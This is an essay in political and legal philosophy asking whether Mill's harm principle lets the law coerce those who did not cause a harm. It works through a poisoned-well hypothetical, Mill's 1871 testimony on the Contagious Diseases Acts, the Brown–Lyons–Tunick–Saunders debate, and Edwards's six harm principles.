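# Whether the harm principle permits coercing people and firms that have not caused harm

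## Mill's principle and the question of whom it lets the law coerce

The harm principle holds that a society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to others. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the principle its classic statement in *On Liberty* (1859), perhaps with Harriet Taylor as co-author. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart adopted a much modified version in the late twentieth century, and his fellow liberals Joel Feinberg and Joseph Raz followed with their own versions.

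The political philosopher Ben Saunders observes in *Reformulating Mill's Harm Principle* that commentators have mostly argued over the line between conduct that concerns only oneself and conduct that concerns other people. Even when nobody doubts that other people are in danger, there is a separate question of whom the law may coerce to protect them. The principle clearly lets the law coerce the person about to do the harm, but it is much less clear what it implies for the shopkeeper who sold him the means, the neighbour who knew and kept quiet, or a company that had no part in it but could stop it.

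### What the principle covers

Mill thought that people judged government interference by their likes and dislikes, and he proposed "one very simple principle" to replace them. Under this principle, people may rightfully use power over a member of a civilised community "against his will" only "to prevent harm to others." In *On Liberty*, Mill applies it to "the moral coercion of public opinion" as well as to legal penalties. He feared social pressure at least as much as magistrates, because it leaves "fewer means of escape".

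Coercion means using force or the threat of a penalty to make someone act, or refrain from acting, against their will. Legal coercion includes fines, licensing requirements and binding duties as well as prison. Advice, argument and pleading are not coercion, and Mill wanted people to use them more.

Mill limited the principle to "human beings in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children and anyone else who still needs the care of others. He also excluded societies he called backward, where he thought despotism legitimate so long as it improved the people under it. Ten (1980) notes in *Mill on Liberty* that the test is whether people can improve through free discussion, that Mill applied it to a society's general level rather than to each person, and that he set a low threshold.

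Mill's principle rules out several common reasons for making laws. A person's own good, physical or moral, "is not a sufficient warrant". Harm to people who consented freely and without being deceived is not sufficient either, so the state has no reason to step in when two boxers hurt each other badly. Offence is also excluded. Many people treat conduct they find distasteful as an injury to themselves, but chapter four of *On Liberty* compares their claim to be spared it to a thief's wish to take a purse that its owner wishes to keep. Mill was not perfectly consistent about this, since he allowed the law to prohibit public indecency as an offence against others, without discussing the matter at length.

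All these exclusions concern society's reasons for interfering. Saunders and Ten both stress that the principle restricts those reasons, and only indirectly the actions a society may interfere with. A town may close a theatre because the building is likely to burn down with the audience inside, but not because Puritans find plays disgusting. So whether the town may stop people going to the theatre depends on what it is trying to achieve, and it is not enough to object that going to the theatre is harmless.

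### The losing competitor

Mill treats harm to others as a necessary condition for coercion but not a sufficient one. In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, he wrote that damage to the interests of others "can alone justify the interference of society", but warned that it does not always do so. His example is competition. Whoever succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains by other people's loss, "from their wasted exertion and their disappointment". Society gives the losers no right to protection from that kind of suffering, and interferes only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force.

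Mill's explanation is that letting people compete serves the general interest. Endörfer (2021), in *Should market harms be an exception to the Harm Principle?*, illustrates the economic version with two cases. In the first, Ann makes her living selling apples at a weekly market, and she loses her whole income when a company opens a stall beside hers selling good, cheap pears. In the second, a drug manufacturer saves money by dumping toxic waste into a river, and villagers downstream suffer liver damage. Most people want the state to stop the drug manufacturer but are much less sure about the pear seller. The usual defence of treating them differently is efficiency. In a perfectly competitive market, buyers gain at least as much from a fall in price as sellers lose, whereas the polluter shifts part of its production costs onto people outside the trade.

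Endörfer doubts that this justifies exempting markets. In his version of the principle, harm gives the state a *pro tanto* reason to interfere, meaning one that other considerations may outweigh. This applies at Ann's stall as well as at the river. Unlike Mill, he also accepts that reasons other than harm might justify coercion.

### Two definitions of harm

Whether the losing candidate suffered a harm depends on which of two definitions we use. On the broader definition, a harm is a setback to someone's interests, meaning the things that make their life go well. On the narrower one, the setback must also violate a right.

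Several interpreters attribute the narrower definition to Mill. They cite his remark that society admits no right in the disappointed competitors, and his statement that people must not injure "certain interests" that "ought to be considered as rights". Saunders disputes this in a later article, *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, and the text supports his reading better. Mill used the competitor to show that harm is not enough to justify interference, and the example shows this only if the loser was harmed. The remark about rights is the first item in a list. Mill adds that a person may hurt others "without going the length of violating any of their constituted rights", and that opinion may then punish him though the law may not. The harm principle also governs punishment by opinion, so these lesser hurts must be harms in the relevant sense.

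The narrower definition still has supporters, and its appeal is understandable because it counts fewer people as harming anyone. It excludes the successful examination candidate and the pear company. It includes the polluter only if someone can show that the polluter violated a right the villagers had. Endörfer's villagers hold no explicit property rights over the river, so this would have to be a right not to be poisoned. Similarly, a bystander who fails to help a stranger in trouble harms the stranger only if the stranger had a right to be helped. In each case, the argument shifts from what someone caused to what other people were entitled to demand.

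That shift can reduce liberty as well as protect it, because when a legislature creates a new right, anyone who violates it counts as causing harm. Mill faced a version of this problem when the secretary of a temperance campaign claimed that the trade in strong drink invaded his "social rights", including a right to security against the disorder that drinking causes. Mill replied that this amounted to a right to have everyone else behave exactly as they ought, and that there was "no violation of liberty which it would not justify." The narrower definition protects people only if something other than current legislation determines which rights they have.

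Holtug (2002) argues in *The harm principle* that the principle protects too little liberty if any bad effect on a person counts as harm. He considers more refined definitions, some based on welfare and some on moral notions, and concludes that none yields a plausible principle. He may be right about borderline cases, but death by poisoning is a harm on any definition worth considering. In a case that clear, the remaining disagreement is about whether the law may coerce people with closer or more distant connections to the harm.

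### The poisoned well

Mill's sentence says that power must be used to prevent harm, but not who must be the source of the harm. Modern restatements differ on this. In Holtug's wording, the state may coerce a person only if it can thereby prevent harm to others, whether or not that person had any part in the harm. In Endörfer's, the state's reason for coercing a citizen must be that the citizen's own conduct is harmful or likely to be. Mill's text can support either version, but a few lines later he adds that the conduct to be deterred must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", which sounds closer to Endörfer's.

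On the *harm-causation view*, the law may coerce only someone whose own conduct causes, or risks causing, harm to others. On the *harm-prevention view*, the law may coerce anyone if doing so prevents harm to others, whoever causes that harm. Scholars have argued since the 1970s about which view Mill held.

Suppose Alan intends to poison a town's well. Bea lawfully sold him the poison and had no reason to suspect him. Carla has learned of the plan and could warn the town with little effort or risk. A water company with no connection to any of them owns the only filter that could save the town once the poison is in the water. Which of the four, if any, may the law coerce?

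Alan is the easy case, even though he has not yet harmed anybody. Mill held that a public authority, or even a private person, who sees someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime" may step in before the crime is committed. More generally, he thought that a "definite risk of damage" to others was enough to take conduct out of the protected sphere. Both views allow the police to seize Alan at the well. The harm principle permits coercion to "prevent" harm, so it would make little sense to require the police to wait until he had caused it.

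The views begin to diverge in Bea's case. Her sale endangers the town only through Alan's later choice, and almost any other customer would have used the poison only to kill rats. In *On Liberty*, Mill thought it would be right to ban poisons if people bought them only to commit murder. Because poisons also have innocent and useful purposes, he preferred lighter duties. The law might require a warning label. It might make the seller keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity sold, and the purpose the buyer gave, and it might require a witness where there was no prescription. When backed by a penalty, these rules are coercive, and they bind every seller, including those whose goods never hurt anyone. Mill hardly worried about the sellers. He said trade "is a social act", which society may in principle regulate, and the liberty he wanted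 to protect was the buyer's. This settles what he would have required of Bea, but not whether he would have required it because selling poison is risky conduct or simply because registers help catch poisoners.

The complaint against Carla is that she failed to act. She did not form the plan or help it along, and the town would be in the same danger if she had never been born. The law could require her to give warning and fine or imprison her if she keeps silent. Mill would probably have approved, since he includes saving a life among the things a person may rightfully be compelled to do. His readers disagree about whether her silence *causes* the deaths or merely allows them, and on the harm-causation view the answer determines whether the law may coerce her.

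The water company is a harder case still. It sold Alan nothing, and nobody there had heard of him. Its only connection to the harm is that it could prevent it, because it happens to own a particular filter. Under the harm-prevention view, the law may order the company to hand the filter over, but under the harm-causation view it may not, unless refusing to lend the filter after the town has asked for it somehow counts as causing the deaths. Mill's case for liberty also rests on the interests of "man as a progressive being", so it is uncertain how much of that case applies to a firm.

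### Open to coercion, or justly coerced

Each of the four raises two questions. The first is whether the harm principle leaves them open to coercion at all. The second is whether coercing them would be justified all things considered, given its drawbacks, the alternatives and the unfairness of singling them out. Mill separates these questions in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. When someone's conduct damages the interests of others, he writes, "society has jurisdiction over it", and whether interfering would promote the general welfare then "becomes open to discussion". Conduct can therefore fall within society's jurisdiction even if interfering with it would be unjustified.

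In *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, Saunders holds that when a competitor loses, society has the right to interfere with the winner but ought not to use it. Ten observes more generally that interference sometimes does more harm than the conduct it stops. Mill gave two sorts of reason for holding back. The person may act better when left to their own discretion than under any control society could apply, or the attempt at control may produce worse evils than it prevents. He used the second sort when discussing poisons. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase would presumably have stopped some murderers, but Mill rejected the requirement because it would make poison always expensive, and sometimes impossible, for honest people to get.

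Keeping the questions apart matters because people can agree about a case for different reasons. Suppose tankers could supply the town with clean water for a month. Hardly anyone would then want the law to seize the company's filter. Someone who holds the harm-causation view would object that the law may not coerce a company that has done no harm, while someone who holds the harm-prevention view would object only that there is an easier way to prevent the harm. If there were no tankers and the town were about to drink from the well, only the first person would still object.

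The distinction also gives the harm-prevention view its standard defence. If the law may coerce anyone whose coercion would prevent harm, nobody seems safe from coercion. Defenders reply that although the principle allows such coercion, most of it would fail the second test. That is a fair reply, but the more cases the second test has to stop, the less the principle itself protects people who have harmed no one but whom it would be useful to coerce. Mill said his principle was "entitled to govern absolutely" how society may compel the individual, which is hard to square with leaving nearly every case to a later weighing of pros and cons.

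## Whether Mill meant causing harm or preventing it

The dispute over whom Mill would coerce began with a problem in his wording. If society may use power against someone whenever doing so prevents harm to others, it may punish a person whose conduct put nobody at risk in order to deter someone else. The philosopher D. G. Brown pointed this out in a 1972 article, *Mill on Liberty and Morality*, and rewrote the principle to avoid it. In his version, society ought prima facie (that is, unless there is a stronger reason not to) to interfere with a person's liberty of action "if and only if his conduct is harmful to others". Mark Tunick (2024) quotes this formula and defends a stricter form of it in *J.S. Mill's Puzzling Position on Prostitution*.

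The formula works only if we read "harmful" broadly. David Lyons (1979), in *Liberty and Harm to Others*, noted that Brown's use of "harmful" also covered conduct that is "at least dangerous". In *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to Tunick, Ben Saunders adds that a law may have to forbid every act of a certain type even if some of those acts do no harm. For example, a speed limit also binds drivers who would have got home safely without it.

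Brown paired his reading of the principle with a view about Mill's ethics. *What is Mill's principle of utility?* (Brown, 1973) summarizes his earlier article as attributing to Mill the belief that no conduct is even prima facie wrong unless it harms others. If Mill believed that, it would be odd for him to let the law punish people who harm nobody, since he would think they had done nothing wrong.

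Lyons kept to Mill's official wording and looked to Mill's applications of the principle for its meaning. He concluded that interference must prevent harm, but the conduct it interferes with need not be harmful. His reading rests on Mill's list of positive duties, such as giving evidence in court and saving a life, which Mill would enforce even against people who do not obviously cause harm by neglecting them.

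Tunick replies that neglecting these duties might count as causing harm. That argument depends on whether omissions can be causes, which philosophers dispute. His more original evidence concerns people who do act, but whose acts lead to harm only through someone else's choice.

### The Contagious Diseases Acts

In the mid-nineteenth century, the British army and navy had roughly 270,000 members, and prostitution was rife in the towns where they were stationed, according to Jeremy Waldron's *Mill on Liberty and on the Contagious Diseases Acts* (2007). Parliament worried about the effect of venereal disease on the forces and passed a series of Acts aimed at the prostitutes. A speaker in a debate on the Acts, recorded in UK Parliament's *Second Reading*, explained how they worked. Under the first, in 1864, a policeman could report to a magistrate that he had "good cause to believe" a woman was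 diseased. She was then liable to be examined and, if ill, sent to hospital. From 1866, the women in these towns also faced periodical examinations.

A woman could consent in writing to the examinations. If she refused, a magistrate decided, without a jury, whether she was a common prostitute. Mill believed that she could then be imprisoned for up to six months if she still refused. The Acts did not require her clients to be examined.

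Mill gave evidence against the Acts to a Royal Commission on 13 May 1871, and the Online Library of Liberty (2016) reproduces the whole exchange. He admitted that he had no practical knowledge of the Acts and had not studied the details, but he thought them opposed in principle to "the security of personal liberty". Tunick reports that Waldron finds Mill's opposition "bewildering" because stopping the spread of disease looks like a clear example of preventing harm to others.

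The chairman, William Massey, put to Mill the best argument for the Acts, which was that the disease spread from people who had risked catching it to their wives and unborn children. Mill replied that a prostitute could infect only a man who had knowingly exposed himself. Any innocent victim caught the disease from that man, he argued, so the law should "bring motives to bear on the man and not on the woman". He suggested that a man who infected a "modest woman" should pay very severe damages, and that an infected wife should have a right to divorce. He thought there might also be military penalties for soldiers and sailors found to be diseased.

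### The client's choice

Tunick takes this answer as evidence that Mill would coerce only the *proximate cause* of a harm, meaning the cause to which we attribute the harm because no one else's later voluntary act intervenes. In his example, I fire at you and miss, you run into the road in panic, and a truck hits you. If the driver could not have avoided you, I am the proximate cause of your injury. If he could easily have avoided you but hit you on purpose, he is the proximate cause. In both cases you would have been safe if I had stayed at home, but that alone does not make me the proximate cause.

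Tunick adds a second condition, that the victim did not consent. If you agree to a duel with me, knowing that I am a good shot, I have not caused you the kind of harm that lets the state step in.

On this reading, the two conditions together mean that the harm principle forbids the state to coerce the prostitute, however many infections that would prevent. Her client agreed to the risk, so his infection does not justify coercing her. His wife did not agree to any risk, but the prostitute's effect on her depends on the client's own choice.

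The comparison with the truck driver is loose, however, because he aims at his victim. Most husbands who brought the disease home presumably did not intend to infect anyone, and some would not have known they were ill. If an intervening act must be deliberate to shift responsibility for the harm, responsibility did not shift to many of these husbands.

Tunick makes his position harder to defend by arguing that Mill also required a malicious intention. Mill wrote that the conduct to be deterred must be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", and Tunick takes "calculated" to mean intended. This would exempt the careless husband, whom Mill wanted to punish severely. Tunick also probably misreads the word. In *Treaty Obligations*, an 1870 essay in the same Online Library of Liberty volume, Mill called the spectacle of half a century of broken treaties "well calculated" to moderate Europe's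 surprise at seeing another one broken. A spectacle has no intentions, so Mill evidently meant that it was likely to have that effect. In *On Liberty*, he most probably meant that the conduct must be likely to harm someone. That still favours Brown's view that the conduct itself must be harmful or dangerous, but it does not support requiring malice.

### What Mill would have allowed

Saunders's main reply to Tunick is that Mill did not rule out examining the women. Mill told the Commission that any examinations should apply to men as well as women, or to men rather than women if not to both. He later said of examining the two sexes that "if the one is, certainly I should say both". If Mill had thought the state could coerce only proximate causes, he should have said that it could not examine the women. Tunick suggested to Saunders in correspondence that Mill's "rather" might have corrected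 a slip, but a slip would not explain why Mill made much the same remark twice.

These passages are weaker evidence than Saunders suggests, because both are conditional. When Sir John Pakington asked whether he was seriously recommending that the police watch men going into brothels, Mill said he was not, "because I do not recommend the Acts at all". People who think a law unjust can still insist that it apply to everyone equally. In another answer, Mill said that if there was a case for preventive measures, it was a case for applying them to the men "and not to the women themselves", and Tunick can fairly cite that answer against Saunders.

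Another exchange is stronger evidence against Tunick's argument. The Reverend John Hannah, one of the commissioners, asked whether, if the disease was really a plague, Parliament was justified in detaining women who were ill to try to stamp it out for the sake of the innocent, even without hope of complete success. Mill answered that this depended very much on how much hope there was. To justify anything of that kind, he said, there "ought to be a very good prospect of complete extirpation", and he understood that even the supporters of the Acts did not expect it. Mill treated the chance of eradicating the disease as close to decisive, but it would have been irrelevant if prostitutes could not be coerced because their clients' choices came between their conduct and the harm.

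When Pakington asked whether the state would be justified in trying to avert the damage to the forces, Mill similarly said that it would, provided the means were not more objectionable than the evil itself. This suggests that he accepted the evil as the state's business and was arguing about how objectionable the remedy was.

Mill had several objections to the Contagious Diseases Acts. He expected the police to abuse a power to detain women on suspicion, however careful they had been so far. He thought compulsory examination degraded women more than men. He suspected that the Acts would increase the number of prostitutes, because others would replace those taken away for treatment. He objected most persistently to the state making vice safe in advance, since thoughtless people would conclude that lawmakers did not think it very bad. Tunick cites the historian Stefan Collini's judgement that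 this official endorsement of vice was Mill's chief complaint. Waldron emphasises that the Acts burdened only one sex. Because Mill had so many reasons to oppose the Acts, we cannot infer much about the form of his principle from his opposition, and Tunick goes too far when he claims that it makes sense only on the harm-causation view.

Tunick also argues that Mill cared more about moral progress than about reducing harm, because Mill disliked making vice safe and rejected licensing prostitutes even though it would have reduced disease. That may well be true, but it has little bearing on whom the state may coerce. Lyons's reading puts a condition on coercion but does not commit Mill to reducing harm by every available means. A state that leaves a trade legal but declines to license it is not coercing anybody.

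Tunick also relies on a remark in *On Liberty*. Mill was considering whether to punish pimps, and he mentioned the oddity of punishing an accessory when the principal "is (and must be) allowed to go free". If the words in brackets are Mill's own opinion, he thought the law had to leave prostitutes alone. As Saunders points out, they appear in a summary of other people's arguments, so Mill may only have been reporting what an opponent would say.

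### Pamphlets and mobs

Tunick's second main example is dangerous speech. In *On Liberty*, Mill said that the press should be free to circulate the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that someone who expresses it to an excited mob outside a corn dealer's house may deserve punishment. Expressing the opinion in either way might lead to the corn dealer's death.

On Tunick's account, the difference between writing a pamphlet and stirring up a mob is causal. A reader who attacks a merchant after reading a pamphlet has made his own choice, and that choice relieves the writer of responsibility. A speaker who works up a mob manipulates people who are too frenzied to choose properly, so no voluntary act comes between his speech and the violence. Tunick considers the alternative that society has jurisdiction over both the writer and the speaker but leaves pamphlets alone because punishing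 those who write them would frighten everyone else into silence. He accepts that this would be coherent but says Mill did not argue that way.

Tunick's contrast does not rule out another explanation. Jacobson argues that Mill thought people had a right to a sphere of liberty, even where interference would prevent harm, and that his defence of speech was never limited to harmless speech. On that reading, the law leaves the pamphleteer alone because publishing opinions falls inside the protected sphere, and his distance from the violence would matter much less.

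The mob example is easier for Tunick than Mill's discussion of tyrannicide, the killing of a tyrant. In a footnote, Mill defended the fullest liberty to argue that tyrannicide is morally right. He added that the law could punish someone for instigating it in a particular case, but only if an attempt had followed and had at least a "probable connexion" with the instigation.

The assassin in such a case may have read the incitement, thought about it for a month and then bought a pistol. On Tunick's definition, the assassin's decision makes him the proximate cause and clears the instigator, yet Mill would allow the state to punish the instigator as well. Saunders reports that Tunick replied, in their correspondence, that an instigator is a proximate cause when no other agent's decision intervenes. That reply covers the mob but not an assassin who made up his own mind, and Mill did not limit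 his footnote to assassins who had lost control of themselves.

Tunick takes the "probable connexion" to be Mill's version of proximate cause. The phrase reads more naturally as a requirement for evidence that the incitement contributed to the killing, and incitement can contribute to a killing even when someone else commits it.

### Drunken policemen and receivers of stolen goods

Saunders finds two more cases outside the passages Tunick discusses. Mill thought that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. If a constable is asleep in a tavern while burglars empty a house, the burglars are the proximate cause of the loss, but Mill would punish the constable too.

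Saunders anticipates the reply that the constable may be the proximate cause of a different harm, because he denied the householders the protection they had a right to expect. This is plausible for someone who has accepted a paid public duty, but it is risky for defenders of the harm-causation view to rely on it. Anyone who fails in a duty deprives somebody of whatever the duty was supposed to secure. If every such deprivation is a harm that the person proximately causes, the causal test will permit coercion wherever we have already decided there is a duty, and it will not help us decide whether there is one.

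The other case comes from Mill's 1868 letter to James Beal. He wanted much greater efforts against people who receive stolen goods, because "if there were no receivers there could be no professional or habitual thieves". He did not know what measures would work, but he was satisfied that the law needed to be stronger or better enforced.

Mill wanted to act against receivers of stolen goods because they make theft a viable living, so acting against them would prevent later thefts by other people. By the time a receiver buys stolen silver, the owner has already lost it through the thief's free choice. One could say that the receiver harms the owner directly by keeping the silver from him, and is therefore a proximate cause of harm, but this was not Mill's reason. His reason is hard to reconcile with a rule that a thief's voluntary choice shields others involved from coercion.

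The cases of the instigator and the receiver are the strongest evidence against Tunick. In both, another person's free decision comes between the conduct and the harm, yet Mill was willing to use the law. So Mill probably did not think that the state may coerce only those who proximately cause harm.

### Being part of the sequence

Lyons may still be wrong, because, as Saunders emphasises, one can drop the restriction to proximate causes and still require the person coerced to have contributed to the harm. Saunders finds such a view in a 1988 article by Samuel LaSelva, who suggested that it is enough to be "part of the sequence of events that results in harm". The prostitute is part of the sequence that ends with the wife's infection, the instigator is part of the one that ends with the tyrant's death, and the receiver helps to bring about later burglaries.

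LaSelva's reading keeps the most attractive feature of Brown's, which is that the state may not coerce a person who had nothing to do with the harm. It also avoids the problem that Mill's examples pose for Tunick. In the poisoned well case, Bea sold Alan the poison, but his decision to murder his neighbours means that she is not the proximate cause of any death. Her sale is still part of the sequence that leads to the deaths, so LaSelva's test permits the state to coerce her, which fits the duties Mill was willing to place on sellers of poison.

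But the sequences that lead to harm are long. The one here includes Alan's landlord, who gave him somewhere to plan the crime, and the carter who delivered Bea's stock that week. If the test covers all such people, it protects hardly anyone who lives among others. It needs a further limit, perhaps that the contribution made the harm appreciably more likely. Mill's phrase "definite risk of damage" might supply one, though he never worked out how it applies to people whose conduct is dangerous only because of what others may do.

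Even with such a limit, LaSelva's reading fits Mill's examples of harmful action at least as well as Lyons's does. The two readings differ only over those entirely outside the sequence, such as the water company that owns the filter and had never heard of Alan.

### People outside the sequence

None of Saunders's examples concerns an outsider. The prostitute, the instigator and the receiver all contributed to the harm. The drunken constable is a less clear case because he mostly failed to stop the harm, but he was on duty and had made himself unfit for the job. Mill's positive duties come closest to covering outsiders, which is why Lyons relied on them.

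Mill's evidence to the Commission slightly supports Lyons's view. Sir Walter James asked whether it would be right to tax people for the measures if the measures applied to the whole population. Mill thought it would, provided that the measures were justifiable, because public health had reasonably become the government's business. A tax is coercive, and most of the people paying this one would have had no part in spreading the disease. But it would have been a small burden shared by the whole community for its own health, which is very different from taking one company's property because it owns something everybody needs.

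The case of innocent women caught up in the Acts is another possible test. Massey asked whether Mill objected only to the chance that the police would bring in a "modest woman", and Mill said that this was "a very great part" of his objection. He argued that when a power is easy to abuse, we ought to presume that someone will abuse it. A woman whom the police wrongly suspected had done nothing to spread disease, but Mill did not argue that the state therefore had no business coercing her. Both Brown and Lyons could accept the argument he did make.

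The end of *The Subjection of Women* (1869), also in the Online Library of Liberty volume, gives some support to Brown's reading. Mill wrote that every restraint on people's freedom of conduct, "otherwise than by making them responsible for any evil actually caused by it", dries up the main source of human happiness. The exception covers only harm that people's own conduct causes, as Brown would have predicted. But the sentence describes what is lost through restraints and doesn't rule any of them out. Lyons could agree that coercing an outsider always involves some loss and add that preventing a massacre is worth it.

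So we cannot tell from Mill's writings whether the law may take the filter. He was mainly worried about a society that interfered with people for their own good or because it disliked how they lived, so he had less reason to think about a harmless bystander whose property or skill other people urgently needed.

Tunick suggests a reason to want the stricter principle. The legislators who passed the Acts presumably thought they were serving the public good, and in effect they gave innocent third parties a right not to face the risk of disease. Tunick thinks Mill may have wanted the causal requirement as a second barrier against newly declared rights of this kind. The state would then also have to show that the person it coerces proximately causes definite damage. LaSelva's test would provide a lower barrier of the same kind, and Lyons's would provide none.

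Tunick says his main purpose is to interpret Mill. He does not claim that the state should adopt the stricter principle, and he admits that Mill's position may not be "entirely satisfactory". His criticisms concern what Mill would let the state do short of coercion. He notes that Mill's refusal to make immoral conduct safer would count against programmes that give clean needles to drug users, which many people support because they save lives. He adds that a state which declines to recognise same-sex marriages may not be coercing anyone, but it still demeans the couples and can harm their children. These are reasonable complaints about Mill, but they do not help us choose between Brown's principle and Lyons's.

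## Judging the act or judging the law, and the charge of using people

Mill's writings do not settle whether the law may coerce people who had no part in a harm, so we must ask which harm principle is worth holding. In *Harm Principles* (2015), James Edwards points out that philosophers who argue about "the harm principle" often have different principles in mind, and that many objections apply to only some of these principles. He writes mainly about criminal law, but most of his distinctions also apply to other kinds of coercion.

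### Six harm principles

Suppose a town council is thinking of banning some activity. Under an *act-centred principle*, the council has to consider whether the activity is harmful. Under an *instrumental principle*, it has to consider whether the ban will probably prevent harm. Under a *purposive principle*, the council's aim must be to prevent harm or to prohibit something harmful.

A ban can meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Banning a harmful activity may prevent no harm, because the ban may make the activity more exciting or leave it to unscrupulous people who do it more dangerously. A ban that covers harmless acts may still prevent a good deal of harm, and Edwards's example is the English offence of battery. It covers any physical contact that the other person has not consented to and that falls outside what people ordinarily expect. Many such touches hurt nobody, but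 if the law allowed the harmless ones, more people would probably touch others believing it harmless, and some of them would misjudge it or start a fight. Even if the council aims to prevent harm, the activity may be harmless or the ban may not work.

A strict act-centred principle requires every act that the law forbids to be harmful. Looser ones cover types of act that tend to cause harm, such as dangerous driving, or acts that cause harm only in combination, such as pollution, or acts that create an unjustified risk. All of these principles concern the consequences of the conduct. If we discovered that criminal law never prevented any harm, an instrumental principle could rule out all criminal laws, while an act-centred one would permit the same laws as before.

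Edwards also separates *constraints* from *permissive* principles. A constraint makes harm a necessary condition for coercion, so coercion that does not meet it is wrong. A permissive principle treats harm as one good ground for coercion among others. Joel Feinberg's principle is permissive, because he thought the state could also use the criminal law to prevent serious offence. Combining the two distinctions gives six principles, and the table shows where Edwards places several well-known writers.

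| | Constraint | Permissive |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental: the law will probably prevent harm | Simester and von Hirsch; Gardner and Shute | Feinberg |
| Act-centred: the conduct is harmful | Simester and von Hirsch, in some passages | nobody named |
| Purposive: the lawmaker aims to prevent harm or prohibit what is harmful | Mill | Husak |

The legal theorists Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch apply the harm principle to both laws and acts. They require evidence that a new offence will help to prevent harm, but they also write that the principle makes us ask of conduct "does it hurt anyone?" Douglas Husak, a philosopher of criminal law, requires that a criminal statute be designed to prohibit a "nontrivial harm or evil". This allows more laws than a requirement of harm alone would, because an act can be evil without harming anyone.

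It is easy to confuse a principle about which acts may be interfered with and a principle about the purpose of interference. Tahzib, in *What Is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, defines the harm principle by the act, as covering choices that harm or risk harming others, and then quotes Mill's sentence about preventing harm as though it meant the same. Patrick Tomlin (2014), in *Retributivists! The Harm Principle Is Not for You!*, suspects that Mill himself missed the difference. Mill made preventing harm the only legitimate purpose of interference, yet he also wrote that people should be free to do as they like "so long as what we do does not harm them".

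The purposive principle does not help much with the poisoned well, because a town that seizes the water company's filter to save lives has the right purpose even if it is mistaken in believing that the well is poisoned. The serious dispute is between an act-centred constraint and an instrumental one. Someone who holds the harm-causation view will naturally adopt the first, and someone who holds the harm-prevention view will adopt the second.

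The second pair do not match exactly, because Edwards describes a narrower instrumental principle that permits a ban only if it prevents harm that people engaging in the banned conduct would cause. A speed limit would pass, since some fast drivers would otherwise hit someone, but an order to hand over the filter would not, unless refusing to lend it counts as causing the deaths. Edwards defends the broader version, under which preventing harm from any source is enough, including harm from natural causes and from people who commit no offence.

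### Complaints and clumsy tools

Edwards sketches two arguments for having a harm principle at all, and they lead to different principles.

The first premise of the *grievance argument* is that the state has no right to impose a duty on you and enforce it unless breaking that duty would give someone else a complaint against you. The second is that nobody has a complaint against you unless your conduct harms them or risks harming them. It follows that the state may not coerce you to stop doing something that neither harms nor endangers others. This constraint is act-centred, and the argument has strong liberal appeal. Tomlin notes that Feinberg thought liberals based the criminal law on a "grievance morality".

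Edwards defends neither premise, though he suggests how someone might defend the first. Perhaps a state has only the powers that its people have given it, or would give it in suitable circumstances, and they would give it power only over conduct that gives others a grievance. But they may not limit its power this way. People who did not know whether they would own a filter or live beside a poisoned well might readily agree to let the state borrow filters in an emergency.

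The second premise is more doubtful. If the company refuses to lend its filter, the townspeople will certainly think they have a complaint against it. The premise implies that they have no valid complaint unless the refusal harmed them, but someone who holds the harm-prevention view would dispute that. People also seem to have complaints about conduct that does them no harm. If a stranger reads your diary and you never find out, you may be no worse off, but he has still wronged you.

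The *clumsiness argument* starts from the harm criminal law does to people. Prison is meant to damage prisoners' lives, and it also exposes them to abuse, addiction and the loss of careers. Their families suffer too. A person may lose a job because of an investigation that comes to nothing or a conviction for which the court imposed no punishment. Other people give up lawful activities for fear of straying into unlawful ones. When the law bans one practice of a religious group, its members may take the ban as a condemnation of their whole way of life, and their self-respect may suffer.

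The argument's next premise is that lawmakers cannot control this harm. The police decide whom to investigate and the courts decide whom to convict, while friends, employers and potential offenders react as they choose. Courts make mistakes, and general rules always catch some people who do not deserve it. So anyone who makes something a crime is likely to do some harm, and when harm results, some of it will almost certainly be undeserved.

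The argument so far is hard to fault, but it also needs the premise that only preventing harm can justify using such a clumsy tool. Edwards calls this premise crucial and says he cannot defend it there. Together, the premises support an instrumental constraint, which requires that banning the conduct will probably prevent harm, but not that the conduct itself is harmful.

One of Tomlin's cases challenges the last premise. Guards driving an old murderer to prison stop the van and let him escape. He is no longer a danger to anyone, and punishing him would deter nobody. Tomlin argues that retributivists, who think murderers deserve punishment even when it prevents no harm, ought to agree that the state may punish the guards. If giving people what they deserve can justify punishing the murderer, it is puzzling that it can never justify a clumsy law.

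Edwards anticipates something like this. He suggests that even deserved punishment is bad for the person who suffers it, so the state always has some reason to avoid it, and that desert is much less likely to outweigh all the other harm that a criminal law brings. That is plausible, but a constraint requires that desert never outweigh that harm. The clumsiness argument gives us good reason to expect that laws which prevent no harm will rarely be worth having, but it does not show that they are always wrong.

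The two arguments also offer the water company different kinds of protection. If the grievance argument is sound, the company can say that the townspeople have no complaint against it, so the state must leave it alone. With only the clumsiness argument, the company can say that coercion has drawbacks, but a town with a poisoned well will think them worth accepting.

### The intruder who takes a nap

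The standard test case for these principles is a trespass that does no damage. Someone enters your house without permission while you are out, takes a nap in your bed and leaves. You never find out, and nothing in your life changes. Most people think the law may forbid this.

Arthur Ripstein (2006), in *Beyond the Harm Principle*, wants to replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", which justifies state power by reference to each person's independence. This principle easily explains the intruder's offence, since he used your house as if it were his. Victor Tadros (2011), in *Harm, Sovereignty, and Prohibition*, thinks this is only part of the truth. He objects that it would let the state prevent harm only when the harm interferes with someone's sovereignty, which offers poor protection to people who lack the capacity for sovereignty. He concludes that an adequate principle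 must draw on both harm and sovereignty.

Edwards reports a related dilemma from the legal philosopher Antony Duff. Defenders of the harm principle can either stretch the definition of harm to cover the nap, which makes the principle empty, or admit an exception, which means the principle is no longer a constraint. Edwards replies that this dilemma arises only for act-centred principles. Under an instrumental principle, we should ask whether there would probably be less harm if the law banned all trespass than if it banned only harmful trespass, with everything else the same.

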